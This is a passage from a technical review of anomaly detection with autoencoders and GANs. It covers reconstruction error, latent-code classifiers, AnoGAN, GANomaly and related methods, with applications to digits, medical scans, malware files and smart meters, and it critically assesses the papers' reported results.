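The point (10, 10) lies on the learned line, so it has no reconstruction error, but its code is ten times the largest normal one. The point (3, −3) has the same code as the centre of the data, so a detector that uses only the code cannot distinguish the two. The network rebuilds (3, −3) as (0, 0), with a squared error of $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$.

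For this network, an input's squared distance from the centre is the sum of a part along the line, which the code records, and a part perpendicular to it, which is the reconstruction error. For (10, 10) these parts are 200 and 0, and for (3, −3) they are 0 and 18. A linear encoder that turns 784 pixels into two numbers discards 782 independent directions of change. A nonlinear encoder has the same problem near any given image, though the discarded directions vary from image to image.

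A detector that requires both scores to be acceptable rejects both points, and the guarantee extends to any autoencoder. Let $A$ be the set of accepted codes and $\varepsilon$ the largest accepted distance between an input and its reconstruction. Whenever the detector accepts $x$, the reconstruction $D(E(x))$ is the decoder's output for an accepted code, and $x$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$E(x)\in A \ \text{ and }\ \|x-D(E(x))\|\le\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{dist}\big(x, D(A)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

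An anomaly can therefore go undetected only if it lies near $D(A)$, the set of images the decoder produces from accepted codes. This holds for both linear and nonlinear networks, however well they are trained.

With an OC-SVM on the codes, $D(A)$ cannot extend far from the training data either. Because the weights sum to 1, an accepted code must have a kernel value of at least $\rho$ with some training code, which for a Gaussian kernel puts the two within

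$$r = \sqrt{\ln(1/\rho)/\gamma}$$

of each other. In the earlier example with training codes 1, 2 and 3, $r$ is 0.85. If the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, every accepted input lies within $\varepsilon + Lr$ of some reconstructed training item. Deep decoders can have a large $L$, so the bound may be loose, but it rules out anomalies at unlimited distance.

Gaps between groups of normal codes remain a risk. A broad boundary around the codes of the 0s and 1s also includes the codes between them, which the decoder may turn into images of neither digit. A tighter boundary, with a larger $\gamma$, excludes wide gaps but also rejects more unfamiliar normal items. It may still accept Bouman and Heskes' blend of 0 and 1, since some normal digits had codes close to that image's code. The blend could therefore pass the error test, the code test and the two combined.

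Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances or densities among codes can reliably catch the anomalies that reconstruction error misses, because many different inputs share each code and constructed anomalies can have codes close to normal ones. They infer this from plots of the code space and did not fit a one-class classifier to the codes. Their objection is convincing for a detector that uses codes alone, and for gaps between adjacent normal groups. It is weaker for a detector that also checks reconstruction error, because most inputs that share a normal item's code are far from its reconstruction and so have a large error.

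### Adding the two scores

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) had already tried the combination on MNIST in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. Their networks, each trained on a single digit, reconstructed some other digits more accurately than about half of the normal test images. The researchers therefore added the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction error, after dividing each by its standard deviation on held-out normal images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a code is from the average normal code, in standard deviations and allowing for correlations between the code's numbers. Neither term can be negative, so a low sum means that both are low, and the argument about $D(A)$ applies here too.

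The table gives the AUCs with the digit 2 as normal data.

| Size of code | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 256 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

For codes of 4 to 64 numbers, the combined score performs about equally well at every size, while reconstruction error alone detects outliers much less well as the code grows. This helps in practice because the best size cannot be determined from normal data alone. Adding the distance worsens detection with two-number codes, probably because the codes of other digits overlap with those of the 2s. It also worsens detection at the largest size, perhaps because hundreds of irrelevant coordinates dominate the distance.

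With the code size for each digit chosen to suit reconstruction error best, the combined score had a higher AUC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. The AUC was slightly lower for the digit 1 and much lower for the digit 5, where it fell from 0.920 to 0.802 with a two-number code. Each network had only one digit as normal data, so these experiments hardly test whether the score detects outliers in the gaps between groups of normal codes. A single Mahalanobis distance would detect such outliers poorly, since it treats the midpoint between two equal groups as the most normal code. Later detectors combine the two signals more flexibly, for example by feeding both to an SVDD.

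### Learned ranges that are too broad or too narrow

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) explain these gaps through the network's range, the set of all outputs it can produce. They assume that normal data consist of several components, such as the digits 4, 5 and 7, and that each lies near its own curved surface, which looks like a flat subspace close up.

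Suppose the normal points lie on the two axes of a plane. An ideal network's range would be just those two axes. If the range grows to the whole plane, it includes every combination of the components, so the anomaly (1, 1) has zero error. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness, after the join, the smallest subspace that contains all the components. If the range shrinks to what the components share, here only the origin, the network loses the differences between normal items. The normal point (4, 0) then has an error of 4 and the anomaly only 1.41, so the detector ranks the normal point as more anomalous. They call a network's tendency to keep only the shared part meet preference.

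A linear network cannot have the ideal range, because if it can output points on both axes, it can also output their sums, which fill the plane. In a toy experiment with two such lines and a two-number code, a linear autoencoder scored an AUC of 0.456, while a ReLU autoencoder separated normal points and anomalies perfectly. With a one-number code, the linear autoencoder had large errors on both normal points and anomalies, and its AUC was 0.422. The range determines the reconstruction errors exactly only if the network always outputs the point in its range nearest to the input, which real autoencoders need not do.

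Nonlinearity makes the ideal range possible, but ordinary training doesn't favour it. Yamaç and colleagues therefore add a push-pull loss, which requires no anomalies. They disturb a normal item $x$ to get $\tilde{x}$, let the network produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of $\tilde{x}$, and penalise

$$\|\hat{x}-x\| + \max\big(0,\ \alpha\|\tilde{x}-x\| - \|\hat{x}-\tilde{x}\|\big).$$

The first term pulls the output towards the clean item, and the second pushes it away from the disturbed one. For example, if $x=(1,1)$, $\tilde{x}=(2,0)$ and $\alpha=1$, a network that copies the disturbed input has a loss of 1.41 from each term, and one that restores the clean point has zero loss. With $\alpha=0$, only the first term remains, and the method becomes a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove added disturbances. The guarantees cover only the kinds of disturbance used in training, so a gap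 that no disturbed item enters may remain.

A second step, nested carving, freezes the first autoencoder and trains another on its codes with the same loss. This is meant to remove combinations of components that the first autoencoder still allows.

### Results on digits

With 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits, enlarging the code from two numbers to nine raised the mean AUC over several random seeds from 0.866 to 0.893. The push-pull loss raised it to 0.897 and nested carving to 0.909. The best version, which also hid parts of the images in training and penalised dense codes, reached 0.929. At the first level, the push-pull loss helped less than the larger code, and its gain was smaller than the variation between seeds. A nested autoencoder without the push-pull loss added nothing, because it could copy the codes.

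The gains varied with the choice of digits. With every digit except 1, 3 and 7 as normal data, push-pull and nested carving together raised the AUC from 0.704 to 0.816. In a set where 1 was a normal digit, they raised it from 0.910 to 0.922, and nearly all of that gain came from the first level. When one digit at a time was normal, the average AUC was 0.947 for a plain autoencoder, 0.985 with the pull alone and 0.994 with push and pull. In these single-digit tests, Yamaç and colleagues chose when to stop training using validation data that included anomalies, which a user with only normal data could not do.

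They also examined which anomalies each signal catches. For the network trained on 4, 5 and 7, they measured the error of the rebuilt image and, separately, how much the nested autoencoder changed the code. They flagged an image if either value was too high. Two tests produce more false alarms than one, so they set each threshold near the 97th percentile for normal images to keep the combined false-alarm rate at about 5%. The table shows the share of images they flagged for each digit not used in training.

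| Foreign digit | Image error | Change in code | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 33% | 96% |
| 1 | 12% | 58% | 60% |
| 2 | 97% | 44% | 98% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% | 84% |
| 6 | 58% | 39% | 64% |
| 8 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 13% |

The second signal is nearly useless for detecting 8s but catches most of the 1s that the detector finds. Yamaç and colleagues conclude that the first network can rebuild a 1 because a 1 combines strokes from the normal digits, whereas the first encoder discards what is unusual about an 8. Both tests miss most 9s, presumably because 9s look so much like 4s or 7s.

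A simpler explanation for the low image error of the 1s is that a 1 has little ink, so there are fewer pixels to get wrong. Denouden and colleagues' results support this. When they trained on 1s alone, reconstruction error separated the other digits from 1s with an AUC of at least 0.998 at every code size, even when the code was as large as the image. With a code that large, the network has no real bottleneck and should be poor at rejecting other digits, unless they are harder to reconstruct anyway.

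The same effect can reverse the ranking. Yamaç and colleagues tested a large pretrained variational autoencoder on photographs, and it rebuilt strongly blurred ones much better than sharp ones because blur removes the fine detail that the network has trouble reproducing. The blurred photographs, which were the anomalies, therefore looked more normal than the sharp ones, and the AUC for detecting them was 0.03.

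### Whether a small bottleneck helps

One obvious response to accurately reconstructed anomalies is to shorten the code. In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) prove that an autoencoder cannot learn the identity function, which copies every input and so detects nothing, if its code has fewer than half as many numbers as the layers on either side. They argue that the linear step through the bottleneck would have to equal the identity matrix, which imposes more equations than there are adjustable weights. A shorter argument gives a stronger result, because a matrix product that passes through $d$ numbers has rank at most $d$ and so cannot be the identity on more than $d$ features.

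This rules out copying every input, but a network can still rebuild particular anomalies. For example, the projection onto the diagonal is far from the identity and still rebuilds (10, 10) perfectly. Cai and colleagues themselves observed that networks below their limit rebuilt some abnormal regions. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code partly to show that the failures they found were not caused by copying.

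Code size matters in practice. The table lists Cai and colleagues' AUCs for reconstruction error on two chest X-ray datasets (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two brain scan datasets (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021).

| Size of code | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
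| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |

A latent code of four numbers works best for the X-rays, but on the Brain Tumor scans its AUC is 0.16 lower than that of the best size, 32. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety among healthy brain scans. They chose the best sizes using test results, and *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, says that existing approaches still depend on doing so.

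*Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) reports that, on particle collisions, a five-dimensional latent code gave better reconstruction than a four-dimensional one but worse detection. The anomalies vary in five dimensions, so the longer code could represent them too. Among four-dimensional codes, those whose shape matched that of the normal data did slightly better than an ordinary flat one.

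*Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (Yong and Brintrup, 2022) argues, by contrast, that they do not. When Yong and Brintrup removed the bottleneck from a range of autoencoders, the networks still did not learn the identity function. With everyday photographs as normal data and images of house numbers as anomalies, the best network without a bottleneck had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.696 for the best network with one. With clothing as normal data and digits as anomalies, the best network with a bottleneck did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.992 compared with 0.990.

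The large gain on photographs came from skip connections, which carry information from the encoder's early layers directly to the decoder. A longer code alone reached only 0.699. Skip connections can be useful when the reconstruction error is the score, but a two-stage detector discards the decoder and gives its classifier only the code. Skip connections would let training leave important information out of that code.

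### Compact features and a later classifier

Features that work best for reconstruction error may work poorly for a one-class classifier. In Cai and colleagues' ideal autoencoder, the code of a diseased scan contains everything about the scan's healthy version and nothing about the disease. The decoder then produces a healthy scan, and the disease shows up in the reconstruction error. But a classifier given only the code could not detect the disease.

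Yamaç and colleagues make a similar prediction about more compact features. As the network gets better at mapping every input onto the normal data, the codes of different normal groups should become better separated relative to their width, but the codes of anomalies should move closer to the normal codes. This would make it harder for a later classifier to separate anomalies from normal items.

To test this, they compared codes before and after the nested autoencoder in 16 configurations, with four choices of normal digits. With the push-pull loss, the normal groups became better separated and the anomalies moved closer to them by all four measures in all 16 configurations. With ordinary training, the normal groups became better separated in only 7 configurations, though the anomalies moved closer by all four measures in 14.

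In the basic push-pull configuration for digits 4, 5 and 7, the median distance from an anomaly to the nearest normal centre fell by 12.4%, but the normal groups also shrank by 10.0%. Relative to the width of the nearest group, the anomalies came only 2.2% closer. This relative shift ranged from 2% to 13% across all the push-pull configurations. It is a better guide to the harm than the absolute shift because a one-class classifier can tighten its boundary when the normal codes contract. Yamaç and colleagues did not train a classifier on these digit codes, so it is unknown how much AUC a two-stage detector would lose.

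Adding a nested level to classifiers trained on codes of electrocardiograms improved the AUC on all five diagnostic tasks, from 0.897 to 0.914 on one of them. The classifiers learned from labelled examples of each condition, and the nested level learned by filling in hidden parts of the codes. The result shows that a second level can produce better features for known classes, which is easier than separating unknown anomalies from normal data.

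## Scans and program files: scoring anomalies with a trained GAN

A GAN's discriminator is trained to distinguish real items from the generator's artificial ones, but its training includes no anomalies. Most GAN detectors therefore use it mainly as a source of features, rather than using its output as the anomaly score, and measure how well the generator can reproduce an item.

### What the discriminator's output means

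As is usual for GANs, $D$ now stands for the discriminator, not a decoder. Its output $D(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is real, and the generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$ into an artificial item $G(z)$. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave both networks the same objective, which the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises:

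$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Let $p(x)$ be the density of the normal data and $q(x)$ the density of the generated items. Each point $x$ contributes $p\log D + q\log(1-D)$ to the objective, which is largest when $p/D = q/(1-D)$. The best discriminator for a given generator is therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

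This compares $p$ with $q$, and a high value doesn't mean that $p$ itself is high. Suppose there are three kinds of normal item and the generator gets their proportions wrong:

| Kind of item | Share of normal data | Share of generated items | $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common normal kind | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Normal kind made too often | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Normal kind never made | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 |
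| Generator's mistakes | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Anomaly unlike any of these | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The discriminator reliably rejects only the generator's mistakes. It also gives a low value to any kind of normal item that the generator produces too often. For most anomalies, both densities are nearly zero, and Goodfellow and colleagues' proof leaves the discriminator undefined there. A real network still outputs a number, but the objective doesn't determine it. A perfect generator makes this worse, since $q = p$ gives $D^* = 1/2$ for all normal data and the discriminator has nothing left to learn.

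Kliger and Fleishman (2018), in *Novelty Detection with GAN*, worked out when the output would be a good score. If the generator produced a mixture of normal items and real anomalies, with density $q = \pi a + (1-\pi)p$, where $a$ is the density of the anomalies, then

$$\frac{1-D^*(x)}{D^*(x)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \pi\,\frac{a(x)}{p(x)} + (1-\pi).$$

This rises with $a/p$, and no other score catches more anomalies at the same rate of false alarms. But training such a generator requires knowing the anomalies. Kliger and Fleishman instead used one that places some of its items just outside the normal data. They trained it to match the average discriminator features of real items rather than to fool the discriminator, and they also used class labels for the normal data.

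### Searching for the closest healthy scan

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, introduced AnoGAN, which was to their knowledge the first anomaly detector built on a GAN. They trained it on a million small patches from 270 scans of healthy retinas, made by optical coherence tomography, which shows the retina's layers in cross-section.

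An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so AnoGAN has to search for the latent vector that best regenerates each new image $x$. It starts from a random $z$ and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce

$$A(z) = (1-\lambda)\sum|x-G(z)| + \lambda\sum|f(x)-f(G(z))|,$$

where $f$ denotes the values in an inner layer of the discriminator. Both networks stay frozen. After 500 steps, the remaining value of $A$ is the anomaly score. Schlegl and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.1$ on the basis of earlier experiments with faces. The two sums run over different numbers of values on different scales, so this doesn't mean that pixels make up nine tenths of the score.

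The test used 8,192 patches from ten healthy and ten diseased scans. A patch counted as anomalous if experts had marked even one pixel as retinal fluid. In the table, sensitivity is the share of anomalous patches that the detector flagged, and specificity is the share of normal patches it accepted. Both were measured at the best threshold for the test data.

| Score | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
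|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's output for the patch | 0.72 | 51% | 90% |
| Adversarially trained autoencoder | 0.73 | 70% | 67% |
| Latent search using discriminator's output | 0.88 | 76% | 85% |
| Latent search using discriminator's features (AnoGAN) | 0.89 | 73% | 89% |

Nearly all the improvement over the raw discriminator comes from comparing the patch with its best reproduction. Schlegl and colleagues credit the pixel difference, which worked well on its own. The test patches come from only 20 scans, so a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence that the discriminator's features are better than its output.

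The autoencoder did badly because it adapted too well to anomalous patches, a failure researchers also found with digits. AnoGAN's generator was not trained to copy its input, which may explain why it is less prone to this. But its score has no term that penalises an unusual $z$, so the search can reach latent vectors outside the range used in training, where the generator has not been trained to produce healthy tissue.

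### An encoder in place of the search

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019), in *f-AnoGAN*, replaced the search with an encoder $E$, which finds a latent vector in a single pass. They first trained a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]$$

under a penalty that stops the score from changing too steeply. This keeps the generator's training signal useful even while its items are easy to recognise. Then they froze the GAN and trained the encoder.

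*Learning normal appearance for fetal anomaly screening* (2020) describes the three training schemes they tried. One generates an image from a known vector and trains the encoder to recover it, by minimising $\|z-E(G(z))\|^2$. This provides a correct answer for every image, but the encoder never sees a real one. Another uses real images and minimises $\|x-G(E(x))\|^2$. The third adds the discriminator's features to the second:

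$$\|x-G(E(x))\|^2 + \kappa\,\|f(x)-f(G(E(x)))\|^2$$

This expression, with each term averaged over its number of values, is also the anomaly score. On retinal scans, f-AnoGAN detected anomalies more accurately than the alternatives that Schlegl and colleagues tested, and two retina experts could not tell its generated images from real healthy ones. The experts' test shows that the images are realistic but not that they are varied, because a generator that produced only one common type of healthy retina could also pass it.

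*Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) illustrates what such an encoder should do. Its network, trained on every digit except 4, rebuilt 4s as 9s, so the parts of a 4 that differ from a 9 count towards the pixel error. This works less well for a 4 written much like a 9, which leaves only a small error.

### Comparing codes instead of pixels

GANomaly trains an autoencoder as the generator and puts a second encoder after it. The first encoder turns the image $x$ into a code $z$, the decoder turns $z$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the second encoder turns $\hat{x}$ into another code $\hat{z}$. Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018), in *GANomaly*, trained the generator on a weighted sum of three differences, in features, pixels and codes. For a single image, it is roughly

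$$\|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\|_2 + 50\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_1 + \|z-\hat{z}\|_2.$$

The anomaly score is the distance between the two codes, $\|z-\hat{z}\|_1$, and does not include the pixel error. Akcay and colleagues reason that the first encoder can encode an unfamiliar object but the decoder cannot reconstruct it, so the second encoder receives an image without the object and produces a different code.

The argument fails if the first encoder leaves the object out of its code. The earlier autoencoder for points on the diagonal rebuilds (3, −3) as (0, 0). Both points have the code 0, so the GANomaly score is zero despite the large reconstruction error. The point (10, 10) may also go undetected, because the decoder rebuilds it perfectly and a linear second encoder returns the original code. A nonlinear second encoder might return a different code for a point so far from the training data, but this isn't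 guaranteed.

Results on real images vary accordingly. Akcay and colleagues tested GANomaly on patches of X-rayed baggage containing guns, gun parts or knives, and on a British government dataset of parcels and bags with concealed firearms. They compared it with AnoGAN and with EGBAD, which trains an encoder alongside the GAN. The table gives the AUCs.

| Anomaly | AnoGAN | EGBAD | GANomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
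| Guns | 0.598 | 0.614 | 0.747 |
| Gun parts | 0.511 | 0.591 | 0.662 |
| Knives | 0.599 | 0.587 | 0.520 |
| Mean of the three | 0.569 | 0.597 | 0.643 |
| Concealed firearms | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.882 |

GANomaly is clearly better on guns but close to chance on knives, which Akcay and colleagues attribute to the knives' simple shape. Their table lists the unweighted mean across objects as the overall AUC (the text gives 0.666 instead), but knives make up more than half of the anomalous patches. Weighting each object by its number of patches lowers GANomaly's AUC to 0.620 and its lead over EGBAD from 0.046 to 0.023.

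GANomaly rebuilt handwritten 2s quite well without having trained on any, but the codes separated them from the other digits. Akcay and colleagues take this as evidence that codes can reveal anomalies that pixels do not. However, they used this same case to choose the code size and the weights of the three losses.

The speed gain is easier to establish. GANomaly took 2.8 milliseconds per digit image, roughly 2,500 times faster than AnoGAN, which took about 7.1 seconds. *P-KDGAN* (Zhang, Chen and Sun, 2020) trained a small network to imitate a GANomaly-style detector, which cut the computation for digits by another factor of 311.

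Ferrari, Fraccaroli and Lamma (2022), in *GRD-Net*, used GANomaly only to rebuild images of factory products and trained another network on artificial defects to find the differences that matter. They worried that many harmless pixel differences could add up to more than the threshold.

### Making the discriminator the classifier

Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*, went back to the discriminator's output but changed what it trains against. They replaced the generator with a reconstructor $R$, an autoencoder that receives a normal image with added noise, $\tilde{x}$, and tries to restore the clean image $x$. The discriminator learns to tell real images from restored ones:

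$$\min_R\max_D\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(R(\tilde{x}))\big)\big] + 0.4\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-R(\tilde{x})\|^2$$

The artificial images are now slightly flawed copies of normal ones, similar to the output of the generator that Kliger and Fleishman recommend. A new image is an anomaly if $D(R(x))$ falls below a threshold. Passing the image through $R$ first should help, because $R$ cleans up normal images and distorts unfamiliar ones. When Sabokrou and colleagues gave 6s and 7s to a network trained on 1s, the output was badly distorted.

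They tested both versions on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs sorted by object. Half the test images were anomalies. With one, three or five categories as normal data, $D(x)$ had AUCs of 0.932, 0.930 and 0.913, and $D(R(x))$ had 0.942, 0.938 and 0.923. On surveillance video of a footpath, where cars and bicycles were the anomalies, the reconstructor lowered the equal error rate from 16% to 13%. This is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed anomalies are equally frequent. A specialised video detector reached 9%.

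Adding the reconstructor gained about 0.01 on photographs, less than the 0.02 to 0.04 that Sabokrou and colleagues gained by changing the size and order of the network's layers. They also warn that the choice of when to stop training is critical. The formula for the best discriminator shows why. If $R$ restored images perfectly, $D$ would again output 1/2 for all normal data. The method works only while the reconstructor is good but imperfect, and they stopped training once its error fell below a small fixed value.

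If the reconstructor rebuilt an anomalous 4 as a well-formed 9, a pixel comparison could detect the change, but $D(R(x))$ would score the 9 as normal because it depends only on the reconstruction. The reconstructor therefore has to turn anomalies into outputs that look abnormal, which its training objective does not require. OCGAN addresses a related problem by adding a discriminator for the latent codes.

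### A separate classifier on GAN features

AnoGAN and its successors compare an item's features with those of its own reconstruction. A two-stage detector would instead compare them with the features of the training data, by fitting an OC-SVM or isolation forest to $f(x)$. It would need no latent search, and no generator after training.

*One-class Steel Detector Using Patch GAN Discriminator for Visualising Anomalous Feature Map* (2021) follows this design. It fits an OC-SVM to 4,096 features from a discriminator that evaluates an image patch by patch. One detector was trained on 2,070 images of normal steel products and another on 5,504 images of sound painted steel on a bridge. The paper reports its results as histograms of the SVM's scores, which do not show whether the SVM does better than the GAN's own score would.

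Published comparisons of the two are hard to find. *Progressive GANomaly* (2022) uses the discriminator as an encoder but includes the OC-SVM only as a baseline. Schlegl and colleagues mention an earlier detector for retinal scans that fitted an OC-SVM to an autoencoder's codes. They object that its user must choose what share of the training data the boundary should cover, but they don't include the detector in their experiments.

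Some indirect evidence suggests that a separate classifier could work. Schlegl et al. and Akcay et al. both plotted the discriminator's features in two dimensions, and normal and anomalous images formed visibly different groups. However, such plots can exaggerate separation, and a one-class classifier has to draw its boundary without seeing the anomalies. The features also come from a network trained to detect the generator's flaws. If those flaws were mostly in fine texture, the features might capture texture well but be of little use for detecting a missing bolt. A fair test would be to fit an OC-SVM to the features of a frozen AnoGAN and compare its scores with AnoGAN's own on the same scans.

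### Program files as images

Wijayasiri, Bacarreza and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection*, trained a GAN only on benign Windows programs and used it to detect malware. Their detector, SAGEGAN, takes each file as a 256 by 256 image with three channels. One channel contains the raw bytes, another shows how unlikely each pair of neighbouring bytes would be in a benign file, and the third shows how far the randomness of the bytes is from its usual level.

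An encoder maps the image to seven style vectors, one for each stage at which the generator builds up its output. During adversarial training the style vectors come from random vectors instead, and extra loss terms pull the encoder's styles for benign files towards the random ones. The basic anomaly score is

$$s_0(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_1 - \log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)},$$

with the reconstruction error averaged over the image. For an ideal discriminator, the second term is $\log(q/p)$, so it has the weakness described above. Wijayasiri and colleagues do not report how well each term works alone.

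The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the distribution of the random vectors, called the latent prior, affects detection. They compared Gaussian vectors of 512 and 48 numbers with vectors of 48 photon counts from a quantum processor made by ORCA Computing, where some of them work. An ordinary computer can simulate a processor this small, so the study tests an unusual distribution, not a quantum speed-up.

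The data were 20,000 benign programs and 10,820 malicious ones from 214 families. Wijayasiri and colleagues trained on half of the benign programs and split the rest equally between validation and testing. A tenth of the malware went into the validation set and the rest into the test set. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, each with a new split. The table gives the mean test AUCs, and the standard deviation across seeds was 0.014 to 0.018.

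| Latent prior | Basic score | After greedy refinement | After learned refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 512 numbers | 0.842 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Gaussian, 48 numbers | 0.859 | 0.889 | 0.891 |
| Photon counts, 48 numbers | 0.857 | 0.892 | 0.894 |

The shorter vectors did better by about 0.016, whichever distribution they came from. Between the two priors with 48 numbers, the final difference is 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.020, and each did better on five of the ten seeds. The photon counts gave a closer match between the styles of real files and the sampled styles, especially in their variance. But this comparison favours the photon counts, because only the photonic version trained the encoder to match those sampled styles. The Gaussian versions trained it to match the random vectors before the network transformed them into styles.

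Latent refinement resembles a very short AnoGAN search that starts from the encoder's answer. It takes three small steps and chooses each from 47 options: stay put, move towards or away from the benign average in one of the seven style vectors, or move either way along one of 16 principal components. The greedy version tries every option and picks the one that best reduces the reconstruction error, with penalties for large moves and unusual styles. The learned version uses reinforcement learning to choose without trying them all, and adds at most 0.002 to the AUC. The refined score is

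$$s_R = s_0 + \gamma_1\Delta + \gamma_2 d + \gamma_3 n + \gamma_4 e,$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance moved, $d$ the final distance of the styles from the benign average, $n$ the number of moves and $e$ the final reconstruction error.

Refinement raised the AUC by about 0.03 for every prior, but the search itself may have contributed little to this gain. Three steps of length 0.05 can shift the 336 style numbers of the smaller models by at most 0.008 each on average (root mean square), so the final styles are almost the same as the initial ones. The term $d$, by contrast, averages about 1 for benign training files. It is the mean squared deviation from the benign average, with deviations measured in standard deviations, so it is in effect a simple one-class classifier on the codes. Denouden and colleagues had already improved results on digits by adding such a distance to the reconstruction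 error. Computing $d$ without any refinement would show how much of the gain comes from the search.

Labelled malware also helped the detector. Wijayasiri and colleagues chose the refined score's weights by comparing the AUC of 225 combinations on the validation files, whereas the basic score had fixed weights. They used the same labels to choose among the training checkpoints. The paper doesn't mention separating the files by malware family, so the validation files probably included relatives of the test malware, an advantage that a detector facing entirely new malware would not have.

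The gain from refinement was about 0.005 larger for photon counts than for the Gaussian prior of the same size, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.046. These are two of eight comparisons made without correcting for multiple testing, and neither would remain significant after correction.

### The cost of searching on smart meters

Some detectors still use the full latent search. In *Evaluating GAN-LSTM for Smart Meter Anomaly Detection in Power Systems*, Orvati Nia, Salehi and Peeples (2026) applied AnoGAN's method to hourly electricity use, with recurrent networks (LSTMs) that process a sequence step by step. They trained on 200 buildings and tested on 206 others, dividing each year into 60-hour windows. Scoring a window takes 300 optimisation steps, where an encoder would need one pass, so the 30,076 test windows needed about nine million steps.

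They name this computing time as a limitation but give no run times. Akcay and colleagues' timing of AnoGAN implies about 14 milliseconds per step if they ran the usual 500 steps. At that speed, a window would take 4.3 seconds and the whole test set 36 hours, although different networks, hardware and batching could change these estimates a lot. The delay would hardly matter for 206 buildings, since a new set of windows arrives only every 60 hours and would take 15 minutes to score. A utility with a million meters would need about 20 processors running at that speed to keep up, or 1,200 to score every meter hourly.

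The table compares the detectors. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with the share of anomalies caught.

| Detector | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| OC-SVM | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| LSTM autoencoder with attention | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| TAnoGAN, an earlier latent-search detector | 0.77 | 0.67 |
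| GAN-LSTM | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The OC-SVM and the isolation forest were given windows of meter readings, not learned features, so their low AUCs do not show how well the two methods would do on the GAN's features. Most of their settings were also left at the defaults.

The GAN-LSTM's reported figures are hard to reconcile. At its threshold, it caught 89% of the anomalous windows and accepted 90% of the normal ones. Those rates would give an AUC of 0.895 even if the detector ranked windows at random within the flagged and unflagged groups. For the AUC to be 0.83, normal windows would have to tend to outscore anomalous ones within those groups, which is possible but strange. The large lead in F1 therefore needs confirmation.

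The reported precision of 0.88 also implies that about 45% of the test windows were anomalous. The share is this high because a single anomalous hour was enough to label a whole window anomalous. If only 2% of windows were anomalous, about 85% of the same detector's alarms would be false.

### How training failures become false alarms

In mode collapse, a generator produces only some kinds of normal item. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a generator trained too much between updates of the discriminator may map many random vectors to the same output. A detector like AnoGAN then wrongly flags normal items of the missing kinds, because no latent vector reproduces them and their pixel error stays high.

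Suppose the generator no longer produces one kind of normal item, which makes up 5% of the normal data, and that these items have the highest scores. With a fixed threshold below those scores, 5% of normal items trigger an alarm. An operator could raise the threshold until only 1% of held-out normal items exceed it, but it would then lie among the scores of the missing kind, and the detector would miss every anomaly that scores lower. The discriminator's output has the opposite bias, as the example with three kinds of item showed. It makes the kinds that the generator produces too rarely look more normal, and those it produces too often look less normal.

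Sabokrou and colleagues argue that mode collapse is less of a concern for their reconstructor because it is trained to restore every normal image in the training set. The same applies to GANomaly's autoencoder. But networks trained to copy their input can also copy anomalies, as GANomaly did with the 2s. Detectors with a free-standing generator therefore risk more false alarms, while those with a reconstructor risk missing more anomalies.

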